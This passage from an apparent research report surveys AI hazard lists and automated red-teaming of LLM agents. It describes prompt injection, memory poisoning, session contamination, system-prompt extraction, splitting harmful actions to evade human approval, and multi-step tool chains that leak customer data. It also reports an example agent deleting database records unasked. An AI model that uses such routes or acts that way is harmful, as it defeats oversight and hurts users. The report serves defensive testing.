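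The attackers wrote down the new hazard, the uncontrollable drone, in the first step, before they had designed any attacks. They found it by doing the hazard analysis independently, so a developer could get the same benefit by having a second group do its own analysis, without attacking anything. A red team that will later work from the developers' hazard list could first spend an hour writing its own and then compare the two. Reading the developers' list first may make it harder to notice what is missing.

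Designing attacks may also have revealed a harm that neither team had listed. One attack shifts a drone's position to damage the base's reputation. Leveson and Thomas include reputation in their definition of a loss, but it isn't among the four losses that both teams named. If a drone strayed over a nearby town, hit nothing, leaked nothing and soon returned to its patrol, the incident would not count as a loss in the defenders' analysis, even though residents might ask the base why a military drone had been filming them.

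## Standard hazard lists and what a year of red teaming added

The two teams in the drone war game each wrote a hazard list for the same system, and the lists were nearly identical. A shared list would save teams from repeating this work, and several organizations now publish such lists for AI systems. But teams that start from the same list may all overlook the same hazards, so it matters whether testing can correct the list.

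### Six scenarios for assistants that search documents

One of these lists covers assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and a language model answers the question based on them. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) presented the list in September 2025 as part of MITRE's work for the US defense department. In the paper's fictional example, an analyst asks such an assistant about competitors and reports the answers to senior managers.

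They give three reasons for using a ready-made list. First, even specialists find it hard and slow to think of a reasonably complete set of hazards from scratch. The German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, likewise notes that a good list often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. Second, long lists overwhelm the program managers and users whose priorities the testers need to know. An STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, and few managers would read them all. Third, many risk taxonomies describe hazards in ways that don't lead to a test, especially for testers with little access to the model.

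To get a short list, Charnetzki and Pomales collected hazards of generative AI from published work, analyzed them with STPA and placed them on a diagram of ordinary use, in which a person enters a question, the assistant answers, the person acts on the answer, and harm may follow. Each step can have protections, such as limits on who may ask what, help with spotting a bad answer, and ways to override it. The six scenarios describe how harm occurs despite these protections.

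A team then adapts the scenarios to its own system. AI specialists rate the technical risk using set questions, such as whether the documents contradict each other, and users rate the effect on their mission. The table gives the ratings for the competitor analysis and the tests that Charnetzki and Pomales suggest.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Red teaming, benchmarks |
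| A user puts the assistant to an unauthorized use | Low | Moderate | Red teaming |
| An innocent request produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red teaming, benchmarks |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | User tests, measures of answer quality, benchmarks |
| The user can't correct a poor answer | Low | High | User tests |
| The user relies on the assistant too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |

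Only the first three scenarios go to red teams. Both scenarios with a high mission impact go to user tests. One of these, in which nobody notices a poor answer, is the only scenario with two high ratings. A red team that took its goals from the rows assigned to it would never try to cause the outcome that worried the analysts most.

That division makes sense if poor answers are accidents, but an attacker can also cause them. Suppose the store collects public web pages, and a competitor publishes one with a false sales figure. The assistant repeats the figure, and the analyst passes it on to the managers. Sakib and colleagues' false note in a patient's record worked similarly. The red team's goal would be to get a false figure into a report as an outsider who can publish one page, and the test would succeed only if the analyst didn't catch it. Charnetzki and Pomales list a malicious user,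 who types requests, but no outsider who tampers with the documents, so this attack would be a new route to a hazard already on their list.

Charnetzki and Pomales address the testing problem with tests at four levels: the whole system with its users, the assistant alone, its components, and the underlying models. Each level requires more access than the one before. A team that can't examine the model can still attack the assistant's guardrails, and they say it can do this during development with standard prompts. Standard prompts are easy to run and repeat, but they mostly produce new instances of attacks that someone has already thought of.

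The list is also so short that it is hard to show that anything is missing. "Unacceptable content" includes leaks of sensitive information, unauthorized material and dangerous technical advice, so almost any harmful answer fits a row. The rows are good for starting a conversation with managers, but a team needs more specific ones to learn anything from asking whether a finding was new.

### Microsoft's first list of agent failures

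In all six scenarios, a person reads the answer and acts, or fails to act, on it. An agent that can send emails or change records may cause harm before anyone has read anything. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a hazard list for such systems, based on failure mode and effects analysis, a method for working out how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues report that the team interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across Microsoft, reviewed code and research, and tried to make existing agents fail.

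The team sorted the list's 27 entries in two ways. The first separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates failures that occur only in agents from those that are familiar from earlier AI systems but more serious in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
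| Only in agents | 4 entries, such as a company forgetting how to do work it has handed over | 6 entries, such as a malicious agent impersonating another agent |
| Familiar from other AI systems | 7 entries, such as invented facts and amplified bias | 10 entries, such as poisoned memory and prompt injection from outside documents |

The safety entries include accidents that can happen without an attacker. In one example, an agent assigned to add records to a database finds storage nearly full and deletes all the existing records to make room. The loss of the PocketOS database was a similar accident.

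Most of the 27 entries describe how something goes wrong, so they are closer to attack routes than to hazards. Bryan and colleagues separately list eight effects, including user harm, incorrect decisions and an agent that can no longer do its job. A red team could put an effect at the root of an attack tree and use the entries, like MATRA's technique catalogs, to look for branches lower in the tree. The system's developers would still have to say which decisions matter and whom a wrong one would hurt.

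Bryan and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) calls it a first iteration.

### Seven additions after a year

The second version came in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives four reasons for it. OpenClaw and similar open-source agents spread faster than security specialists could prepare for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the standard way to connect models to outside tools. Agents that operate a computer through its screen went from research into products. The red team had also spent twelve months attacking deployed agents, and its results "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures it had not anticipated.

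Microsoft added seven entries but doesn't sort them by origin. The last column of the table gives each entry's main origin, inferred from Microsoft's stated reasons for it, and the third column lists the entry in the 2025 list that seems closest.

| Addition | What happens | Nearest 2025 entry | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool description from a third party contains instructions that change the agent's behavior | Malicious functions | New technology |
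| Abuse of plugin protocols | A server abuses the trust built into the protocol, for example by overriding the behavior of a trusted server | Malicious functions | New technology |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A screen contains instructions that people don't notice | Prompt injection from outside content | New technology |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning | Testing |
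| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, or the rules for when it asks for approval | None | Testing |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that resemble the real task change what the agent is trying to achieve | Agent compromise | Finer distinction |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check | Agent impersonation | Unclear |

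Three of the additions follow mainly from new technology. In 2025, researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in software related to MCP. OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that posed as trading bots and stole passwords. Anyone who followed security news could have added plugin abuse to the list without testing an agent. Testing still played some part. Microsoft says its operational experience showed that computer-use agents needed their own entry.

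The clearest evidence that testing changed the list comes from context contamination and capability disclosure. Contamination worked well and was hard to detect, because neither the planted information nor any later step looked suspicious alone. A defender would have to analyze the whole session, which most of the systems the team attacked could not do. An analyst who examined an agent's functions one at a time, or a tester who sent single messages, could easily miss such an attack.

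Many of the red team's most damaging attacks included getting an agent to reveal its hidden instructions. A chatbot that does this mostly embarrasses its owner, but an agent may also show an attacker which tools it has and what would make it ask a person for approval. The testers often got this information just by asking. The 2025 list had no entry for such disclosure, although one of its examples involved an attacker who had worked out the structure of a group of agents.

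Neither discovery is clearly a new hazard. Contamination is a new route to an incorrect decision, which was already one of the eight effects. Disclosure comes closer, since the agent reveals confidential information about itself, but Microsoft added it mainly because it makes later attacks easier. The other five additions also lead to effects on the 2025 list. The year of testing and new technology changed the routes much more than the harms, so a list of harms may stay useful longer than a list of attacks.

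The visual attack might be a new instance of prompt injection, since the 2025 entry covered any data source that an agent reads, which would include a screen. Microsoft, however, sees no meaningful precedent for the attack in the first version of its list. The separate entry is still useful to testers, because someone working from the general entry might send emails and documents and never think of placing a button outside the visible part of the screen.

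### What the tests confirmed

The attacks that succeeded most often were already on the 2025 list. Getting around human approval succeeded most consistently. Prompt injection from outside content and poisoned memory were also frequent, and the testers often combined them by using a document to plant an instruction in the agent's memory. In several tests, one outside input led to stolen data or access to other systems, with no human action after the agent started.

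Some of the methods within these familiar entries may have been new. The 2025 example of an approval bypass was fatigue, in which a user receives so many requests that they approve a harmful one without reading it. In the 2026 results, testers also exploited agents that asked for approval only some of the time, and split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need approval. Planning only for fatigue would not have prepared a developer for either method. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human approval "a systemic risk" because the system under attack often controls when approval is requested.

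Microsoft gives no numbers for these findings, such as how many agents it tested or how often each attack worked, and it doesn't name the predictions that testing falsified. Its comparison of the two versions also doesn't cleanly separate prediction from testing. The 2026 post describes the first version as largely forward-looking, but the 2025 announcement says the team began by cataloging failures from red teaming Microsoft's own agents, so the first version already included some of what testing could teach. In the war game, by contrast, the defenders wrote down their expectations before the attack, so Walsh and colleagues could count what the defenders had missed.

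All seven additions describe attacks or information that helps an attacker, although 11 of the original 27 entries were safety failures. Agents became much more common that year, so they probably developed new kinds of accident too. The additions probably include none because a security team spent the year looking for security problems. A hazard that needs no attacker, such as an agent that quietly files an urgent complaint as answered, could stay off the list through many more years of this kind of testing.

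Attacks in the field also differ from the red team's results. Mondaq reports that Microsoft monitored AI workloads on its Azure cloud service for 90 days. Malicious links in the output of models and tools made up 52% of the attack activity it observed, and jailbreaks made up 16%. Neither the 2025 table nor the additions have a separate entry for malicious links, though they can result from listed entries such as prompt injection. Monitoring can count only the attacks it recognizes, and links are probably easier to recognize than a slowly contaminated session. A team could reasonably use the field data to decide what to test first and the red team's results to decide which attacks to add to its monitoring.

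Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a similarly early revision to the company's taxonomy, nine months after the first version. Comparing several lists is an easy way to find gaps, but the lists may share authors. Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, says in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* that the red team helped shape OWASP's ten main risks for agents. Agreement between those two lists is therefore weak evidence that either is complete.

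### Whether findings reach the list

Microsoft's red team could change the list because the team had written it, but red teamers seldom control a company's commitments on catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

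One criterion is whether a company commits to searching for kinds of risk not yet on its list, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers have no prescribed target. No company scored above 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, but no company describes a process for finding them. Scores were equally low for committing to use red-team findings to update the company's models of how harm could happen.

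Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, the joint lowest result, even though around that time its red team was gathering the findings that would change its agent list. This shows a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They judged what companies promise in one document, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The mismatch may also show a gap within Microsoft, because a discovery in one team's taxonomy doesn't automatically change the policy that governs whether a model is released.

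Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write G42's policy, which came third. Neither point much affects the finding about unlisted risks, because all twelve companies did badly in that area.

Interviews with testers suggest some reasons why findings may not make it into hazard lists. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming for generative AI or work closely with it. Company red teams often negotiated their plans with developers and clients. One tester was on a team of four that checked a social media bot against a list of banned keywords. Each member had their own section, and their discussions never went beyond the list. Another tester worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms.

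Findings outside the test plan were sometimes unwelcome. A team testing weather prediction software got into the system behind it and paused the sensors that supplied its data. One of the testers told Ren and colleagues that the leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when flaws in the basic design are expensive to fix.

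A hazard table that the developers graded beforehand might help in such an argument. If they had rated "forecasts continue after the sensors stop" as hazardous, they would have to dispute their own rating to dismiss the finding. But they could also leave an expensive problem out of the table. A red team can reduce this risk by asking who wrote the table and by having the right to report harms that aren't in it.

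Ren and colleagues found that defense teams often see a hazard list's categories in advance and strengthen the system against them. Managers may then push testers to try something new. One told his team to use their imagination because engineers would already have fixed any documented attack. That assumption is risky because a fix for one version of an attack may not stop a slightly different one.

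Giving defenders a list of hazards before a test undermines the test less than giving them a list of attacks. A developer who prepares for a listed attack, such as a known phrase in an email, may block only that phrase, but one who prepares for a listed hazard, such as a warm vaccine store with no alarm, may add a separate alarm that also works against attacks nobody has thought of.

The interviews don't establish how common any of these problems are. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, most tested for harmful content rather than agents' actions, and all worked in China. However, deadlines and annoyed clients are not unique to China.

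### Turning discoveries into permanent tests

Repeating a fixed list of tests, unlike open-ended testing, shows whether a system has improved since the last version, or which of two systems resists attacks better. The two OpenClaw benchmarks used different emails, so a buyer couldn't compare one product's score on the first with another's on the second. A fixed list also lets an auditor see which rows a team skipped, while an auditor of an open-ended session can't see which ideas never came up. Stelling and colleagues could show that a commitment was missing from all twelve policies only because they applied the same criteria to each.

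Microsoft's red team favors using both benchmarks and red teaming. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports the team's conclusion that benchmarks have their own benefits, while red teaming is better at dealing with new kinds of harm. In the team's example, a language model combined persuasion techniques with speech software to automate a scam. A standard set of questions would have trouble covering this, because the harm comes from the combination.

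Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a way to connect the two kinds of testing. The framework is for software such as clinical research platforms, where developers have to document how they tested each version. It starts from six fixed categories of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse. Red teaming has two stages:

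1. In the exploration stage, people or automated attackers look for any input that makes the system break its limits on safety, privacy or scope.
2. In the consolidation stage, the team selects some of the successful attacks, makes them reproducible and adds them to the permanent tests.

The most important permanent tests form a fixed set, which the team reruns whenever the model, its instructions, the search software or a large part of the document collection changes. The team checks whether the system still meets the same requirements, such as refusing to give a diagnosis. It doesn't compare the wording of the answers, which may differ each time.

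OWASP's manual also turns successful attacks into regression tests. Zhou adds that exploration has to continue, because fixed sets of prompts become outdated as models and their uses change. Zhou's framework came partly from work on an assistant for a clinical research platform. Nobody has evaluated it across several organizations, as Zhou acknowledges, so it isn't known whether it reduces incidents.

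In Zhou's consolidation stage, new attacks go into the existing tests for policy, privacy or factual accuracy, but Zhou doesn't say what to do with a finding that fits none of them. The team would probably put it under the closest heading. That would keep the same attack from recurring but wouldn't prompt anyone to look for similar harms. Microsoft's update went further and gave context contamination its own entry, so every team using the list has a reason to look for its own examples.

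In the vaccine store, the attack that uses false alarms to get staff to mute the alerts would call for both steps. The permanent test would send a series of false alarms and check whether the agent limits or combines them. Checking whether a tired pharmacist mutes the phone would take a drill with real staff. The developers should also add a row to the hazard table for repeated false alarms, graded worse than a single one, so that the next attack tree includes them.

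Changing the list makes results harder to compare over time. An unchanged system that had passed tests for all 27 of Microsoft's original entries in May 2026 would have covered only 79% of the list in June, when it grew to 34. Developers can avoid this problem by stating which version they used and reporting results for the original entries separately from the additions. Scores on the original entries then show whether the system has improved, and the red team can take its next goals from the additions if the system scores low on them.

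## Agent red teaming that starts from tools instead of hazards

The standard hazard lists all began with harms or failures that somebody had already seen or imagined. A red team can also begin with an agent's tools and ask what harm they make possible. These tools are the functions that let the agent read an inbox, change a record or send a payment. In the vaccine store, this would have drawn attention to the appointment lists that the hazard table left out. Developers usually have a list of tools already because they have to connect each one to the agent, but a single entry such as "run a command" can cover almost anything.

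### Tests generated from a tool list

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, automate this approach. Their program needs a description of the agent's tools and a broad category of risk, and works in four steps:

1. A language model lists specific outcomes that the tools could produce. For the category "leak sensitive information", these might include leaking a social security number or an email password.
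2. For each outcome, the model writes test cases one at a time. It sees the earlier cases and has to use a different sequence of tools or a different cause, such as a hostile email instead of a hostile user.
3. The agent tries each test.
4. If the agent avoids the harm, another model reads what it did and rewrites the test, up to three times. It may add urgency, for example, or an appeal to authority.

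The rewritten test must keep the same outcome and sequence of tools, so if a safeguard blocks a route, SIRAJ looks for more persuasive wording rather than a way around the safeguard.

The SIRAJ paper tests its method on 16 agents built from 123 tools for email, banking, travel and similar tasks. It generates 30 tests for each of four risk categories per agent, or 1,920 in all, and reports 2 to 2.5 times the coverage of simpler methods. It measures coverage of tool use as the average number of different tool sequences in the tests for one agent and one category.

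| How the tests were generated | Different tool sequences |
|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, an existing fixed set of tests | 5.8 |
| A model writes 30 tests independently | 15.6 |
| A model lists outcomes first, then writes tests independently | 18.3 |
| A model lists outcomes first and sees its earlier tests (SIRAJ) | 28.4 |

SIRAJ produced 1.8 times as many sequences as a model writing tests independently, and most of the gain came from showing the model its earlier tests. The comparison with Agent-SafetyBench mostly reflects the number of tests, because that benchmark has only 429. When the researchers cut SIRAJ's tests to the same number, the averages were 6.6 and 5.8.

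The 2.5 figure is for outcomes, and it depends on how many SIRAJ is asked for. The independently written tests covered 6.68 different outcomes on average. In the main experiment, the researchers asked SIRAJ for only six per category, so it could cover no more than that. They also tried asking for up to 15, which would give at most 2.2 times as many as the independently written tests. A tester can ask for more outcomes, but a higher ratio is little evidence that the extra ones matter.

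All these counts are of planned tests. In 63.5% of successful attacks on an agent running GPT-5-mini, the agent carried out the whole planned sequence.

### Walking backwards through 914 tools

Some harms take several steps that each look harmless. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that compresses an important document, deletes the original because a copy exists, and later clears out old compressed files. Each request is reasonable, but together they destroy the document. In STAC, a language model receives the tool list and one of ten failure modes and proposes a chain of two to six tool calls. Another model runs the chain to check that it works.

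Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, argue that a model choosing the tools will favor combinations common in its training data, so they take the combinations from a graph of the tools instead. The red-team model, Claude Opus 4.8, first describes each tool by what it requires, what it changes and what harm it could contribute to. It then draws an edge from one tool to another wherever the first tool's effect can meet one of the second's requirements. For example, it draws an edge from the tool that creates documents to the file-sharing tool, which requires a document to share.

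For 30 simulated services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, the graph has 914 tools and 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of the possible connections. On average, 32 tools could come just before a given tool. Tracing back two steps from a tool therefore gives roughly 1,000 paths, and tracing back three gives roughly 33,000, far more than an analyst could review by hand.

X-AgentRed searches these paths backwards:

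1. It picks a harm from a list of ten, such as economic harm, and a tool associated with that harm.
2. It steps back along a random incoming edge to a tool that could come before, and repeats this up to a maximum length.
3. It reverses the path and writes a scenario around it, with an ordinary user request, a starting state for the services, and a factor that could turn the work harmful, such as an information leak between services.
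4. The target agent carries out the request. Two language models then judge whether harm occurred, whether its cause was plausible and whether every request was benign.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to settle a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The path has 12 steps across four services. The agent collects the customer's address, purchases and refund details, then posts them to a Slack channel that the company shares with an outside debt collector.

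The walk resembles reading an attack tree from the root down, because both start with a harm and work backward to what could come before it. Each step back corresponds to taking one branch of an OR node, but the graph has no AND nodes. For example, sharing a file requires a document, a recipient and permission, which a tree would join with AND. The walk follows only one of these requirements, so the scenario has to supply the others. If the agent gets stuck because a requirement is missing, X-AgentRed adds it to the graph and rebuilds the earlier part of the path.

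An attack tree can include anything an attacker might do, such as cutting a cable, while the graph contains only the agent's own tools. But each tool appears in the graph only once, however many paths use it, so shared steps are visible. In the vaccine store's tree, a shared step was hard to spot because the same message appeared in two places. Tracing back from the store's email tool could reach the appointment lists in one step, but it would never reach the pharmacist muting the phone, because that isn't one of the agent's actions.

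### How X-AgentRed compares with its baselines

Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios from each method against each of four agents. Besides STAC, they included TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones and revises its prompts after each attempt.

| | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that caused harm, out of 1,000 | 192 | 105 | 27 |
| Share of the 914 tools used, averaged over the agents | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
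| Tool calls per scenario | 23.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

X-AgentRed caused harm more often than the other methods against every agent, from 7.6% of scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% with GLM-5.2. It also used far more of the available tools, partly because its scenarios were longer. STAC used a much smaller set of tools but produced 866 different tool sequences, close to X-AgentRed's 998, so the size of X-AgentRed's advantage in variety depends on the measure.

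The 19.2% average also depends heavily on whether both judges must agree that harm occurred. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the target, the rate was 19.6% of scenarios when both had to agree and 50% when either was enough. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable because the same rule applied to all of them.

The judges traced the harm to the agent's first turn in only 1.1% of scenarios. In most of the others, the red-team model, playing a benign user, kept sending follow-up requests, adapted to the agent's replies, until harm occurred or the turns ran out. Each request had to look innocent, but few real customers are so persistent in making requests that lead toward harm. The same model also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, so the services may have suited the scenarios better than real ones would.

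Li and colleagues report a 91.2% average success rate for STAC, compared with 10.5% in Jung and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues gave the agent an invented history in which it had already completed every step except the last, while Jung and colleagues made it start from the beginning. The models and judges also differed, so neither rate is a good guide to how a new agent would perform.

### Systems that take their goals as given

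Other red-team systems search only for routes to a given goal. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that takes a malicious goal and a check for whether that goal has been reached in the simulated environment. The attacker chooses where to plant text (in the user's request, a tool description, an add-on or a document the agent will read) and tries again if it fails.

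A team of 17 specialists wrote the goals and spent about 16,000 hours on the platform and its tests. They extracted more than 300 risk categories from over 60 policies, including the EU AI Act and companies' usage rules, and turned them into about 4,000 goals. This is close to deriving goals from a hazard list, except that the list comes from regulators and software companies rather than the developers of a particular agent.

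Even when researchers supply the goals, attacks can take unexpected routes. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an email, a chat message and a calendar note each contain a routine-looking task, and the tasks together result in a payment to the attacker. Almost all agents refused when the researchers directly asked them to pursue the malicious goals. The optimized third-party attacks succeeded in 17.7% to 55.7% of tests, depending on the agent. Those rates partly reflect selection, because the researchers kept attacks that had already worked on another agent.

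The security company Dreadnode automates more of the attack. In Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, an operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, writes the code and reports the results. Dreadnode tested the agent on 68 goals from its own collection, all concerning harmful content or bias. The agent made 674 attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%.

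The 85% rate is generous, since the same table counts 401 full successes (59.5%), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings", which is 152 more than the full and partial successes combined. There were also 152 low-severity findings, so the rate apparently includes attacks that the model refused.

Even if the 85% is correct, it is an average over 68 chosen goals. Suppose a red team wrote 68 goals about the vaccine store's temperature and alarms. It could reach all of them or none and still not know whether the agent leaks appointment lists. A high rate might point to a general weakness, because one flaw can let an attacker reach several goals, but the developers still wouldn't know which other harms are possible. A low rate is worse because they might conclude that the agent is safe. Dheekonda and colleagues let the operator decide what to probe. They acknowledge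 that no fixed catalog of attacks is complete, and their list of goals is incomplete too.

### Coverage as a second measure

Success rates similarly miss methods of attack that were not tested. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let R(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacks of type *c*. An attacker needs only one type that works, so the relevant number is the lowest R(*c*) over all types. A test that covers only some types finds the lowest R(*c*) among those, which is at least as high as the true minimum, so leaving types out can make an agent look safer than it is but never less safe.

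They cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an unrestricted adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to disguise its text as a separate turn of the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used that method too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

Damianakis and Psounis therefore measure coverage as well as success, counting how many kinds of prompt injection worked at least once. Their program, AutoPI, tries every kind in a published taxonomy, which divides 34 techniques into 132 narrower ones. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no competing program exceeded 65%. The same taxonomy guides AutoPI's search and defines the score, which could give it an unfair advantage, so the researchers labeled every program's attacks from their text alone and also measured variety without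 using the taxonomy.

SIRAJ counts sequences of tools, X-AgentRed counts tools used, and AutoPI counts ways of writing the injected text, so a buyer can't compare their numbers. A full score means only that testers have covered every item of the kind counted, which can happen quickly. In the tests of OpenClaw, *AutoRedClaw* covered all nine of its risk categories and all twelve of its attack strategies within its first 500 successes. After that, neither list could show whether the tests were still finding anything new, although the number of combinations of category and strategy kept growing.

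Coverage also doesn't measure severity. A test that uses every tool in the vaccine store once could spend as much effort on the delivery calendar as on the cooler.

### Whether tools escape the listing problem

The harm categories in these systems still come from lists. SIRAJ's seven come from Agent-SafetyBench, and X-AgentRed's ten come from four earlier frameworks. The tools help by making the categories specific. "Leak sensitive information," for example, becomes useful to the vaccine store only when someone connects it to the appointment lists. But neither program would test for a kind of harm outside its categories.

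Like the six scenarios for document assistants, the categories are also so broad that a gap would be hard to notice. In 11 of X-AgentRed's 192 successes, both judges found harm but didn't agree on any category. The judges may have read the labels differently, but a team looking for new hazards could start with cases like these.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing without a list. It describes a Google program that examines an agent's tools before testing and derives possible bad consequences from three features: tools that can change something, stored information that persists, and outputs that could reveal private data. The program then maps how outside text might travel, for example from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an email. As tests run, it marks each link in the path as supported, blocked or untested, and doesn't treat a failed attack as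 proof that a link is safe.

For the vaccine store, starting from the tools would probably suggest the leak even if no one supplied a privacy category. Someone still has to decide which changes are harmful, because a tool that edits the appointment list could help a clinic or disrupt its work, and the tool's description won't show which.

Starting from tools makes harm by omission hard to find, as starting from assets did in MATRA. The store's most serious failure is an alert that never arrives, which an agent can cause without calling any tool. ASPIRE looks for actions, changes and revealing outputs, and X-AgentRed's paths end at a tool that contributes to harm. A tool-based search might find a way to switch the alerts off, if there is a tool for it, but nothing obvious would lead it to test what happens if the agent fails to send one.

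New findings are therefore most likely to come from the routes, especially those that combine tools from different services. X-AgentRed's 192 successes followed 190 different planned paths, but a different path isn't always a new route. For example, replacing one note-reading tool with another before the agent unlocks a car gives a new path to the same mistake. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of variety don't count distinct causes of failure.

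In their comparison of search strategies, random walks caused harm in 18% of scenarios. Variations on paths that had already worked caused harm in 27.7%, because they kept the steps responsible for it. Many of those successes are probably new instances of harms already found. Repairing failed paths succeeded in only 15.5%, but each success opened a path that had been blocked before.

The best test of this trade-off is an experiment with ASPIRE, as Damianakis and Psounis report it. ASPIRE normally combines two searchers, one that looks for unfamiliar vulnerabilities and one that confirms and extends those already found. The researchers ran each alone:

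| Searcher | Attack success rate | Different vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Extends known vulnerabilities | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looks for unfamiliar ones | 40.0% | 81 |

Judging the searchers by success rate would favor the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The vulnerability count is only a rough measure of new routes, because ASPIRE counts each new combination of consequence, method and place of injection, and two combinations may exploit the same flaw. The experiment also doesn't compare starting from tools with starting from hazards. That would require one team to work from an agent's hazard table and another from its tool list.

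Starting from tools also produces far more candidates than anyone can test. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned the code of 67 agent projects for sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening network connections, and found 23,866. Cui also reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviors. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards stopped the other 20. The 22 weren't a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for other cases, but they show that having a dangerous tool doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous.

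Once analysts have used the tool list to add any missing rows to the hazard table, its severity grades can help sort the paths. The red team could then spend most of its time on paths that end in the most severe hazards and reserve some for random walks through the rest.

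## Experiments on how guidance changes what testers find

How much time a red team should set aside for open searching depends on how much a list of hazards helps testers and whether it also keeps them from looking elsewhere. Researchers have measured the effect of written guidance on AI attackers and, separately, on people who look for threats on paper. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, the largest of these experiments, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the same automated attacker 45 different sets of instructions and compared how often its attacks worked.

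### What red teams are told to do

Feffer and colleagues first collected 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them and programs in the other 190. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, the range of harms, the examples and the rules. One exercise told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk area and divided it into categories. Instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words, and time limits for people ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

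Instructions for human testers usually stated an objective, and many forbade certain actions, such as deleting data. Instructions for AI attackers usually assigned a role and told the attacker to ignore ethical limits. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common. Some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, so readers can't always check for such differences.

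### Forty-five versions of the instructions

To find out whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real instructions that organizations had written for human testers. They came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model rewrote each instruction to target a new harm. There were three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) and three levels of detail for each, which made 45 versions.
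2. The attacker, an open model called GLM-4.7-Flash, read each version and wrote 100 attack prompts.
3. For each of five open target models, a standard attack program had the attacker revise its prompts in response to the target's replies. This made 22,500 attacks.
4. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

After technical failures, 20,812 replies remained to analyze. The attacker, the revision program and the judge stayed the same throughout, so any difference in success had to come from the instructions, the target or chance.

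The researchers chose the harm and the level of detail, but they took three other features as they were in the original texts: length, whether the text gave examples of what to try, and whether it defined the harm. Evidence about these three is weaker because an instruction with examples, for instance, also differs from one without them in many other ways.

The analysis used a logistic mixed model, which predicts the odds of success for each attack. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model is:

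log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + detail + length + examples + definitions + harm + original text + target model

The last three terms give each kind of harm, each of the five original texts and each target its own starting level. Without them, if a feature happened to appear mostly in one good text, the analysis could attribute the effects of everything else in that text to that feature.

### Which instructions worked best

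About 17% of all attacks succeeded. The rates for each feature were as follows.

| Feature of the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail: broad, middle, narrow | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
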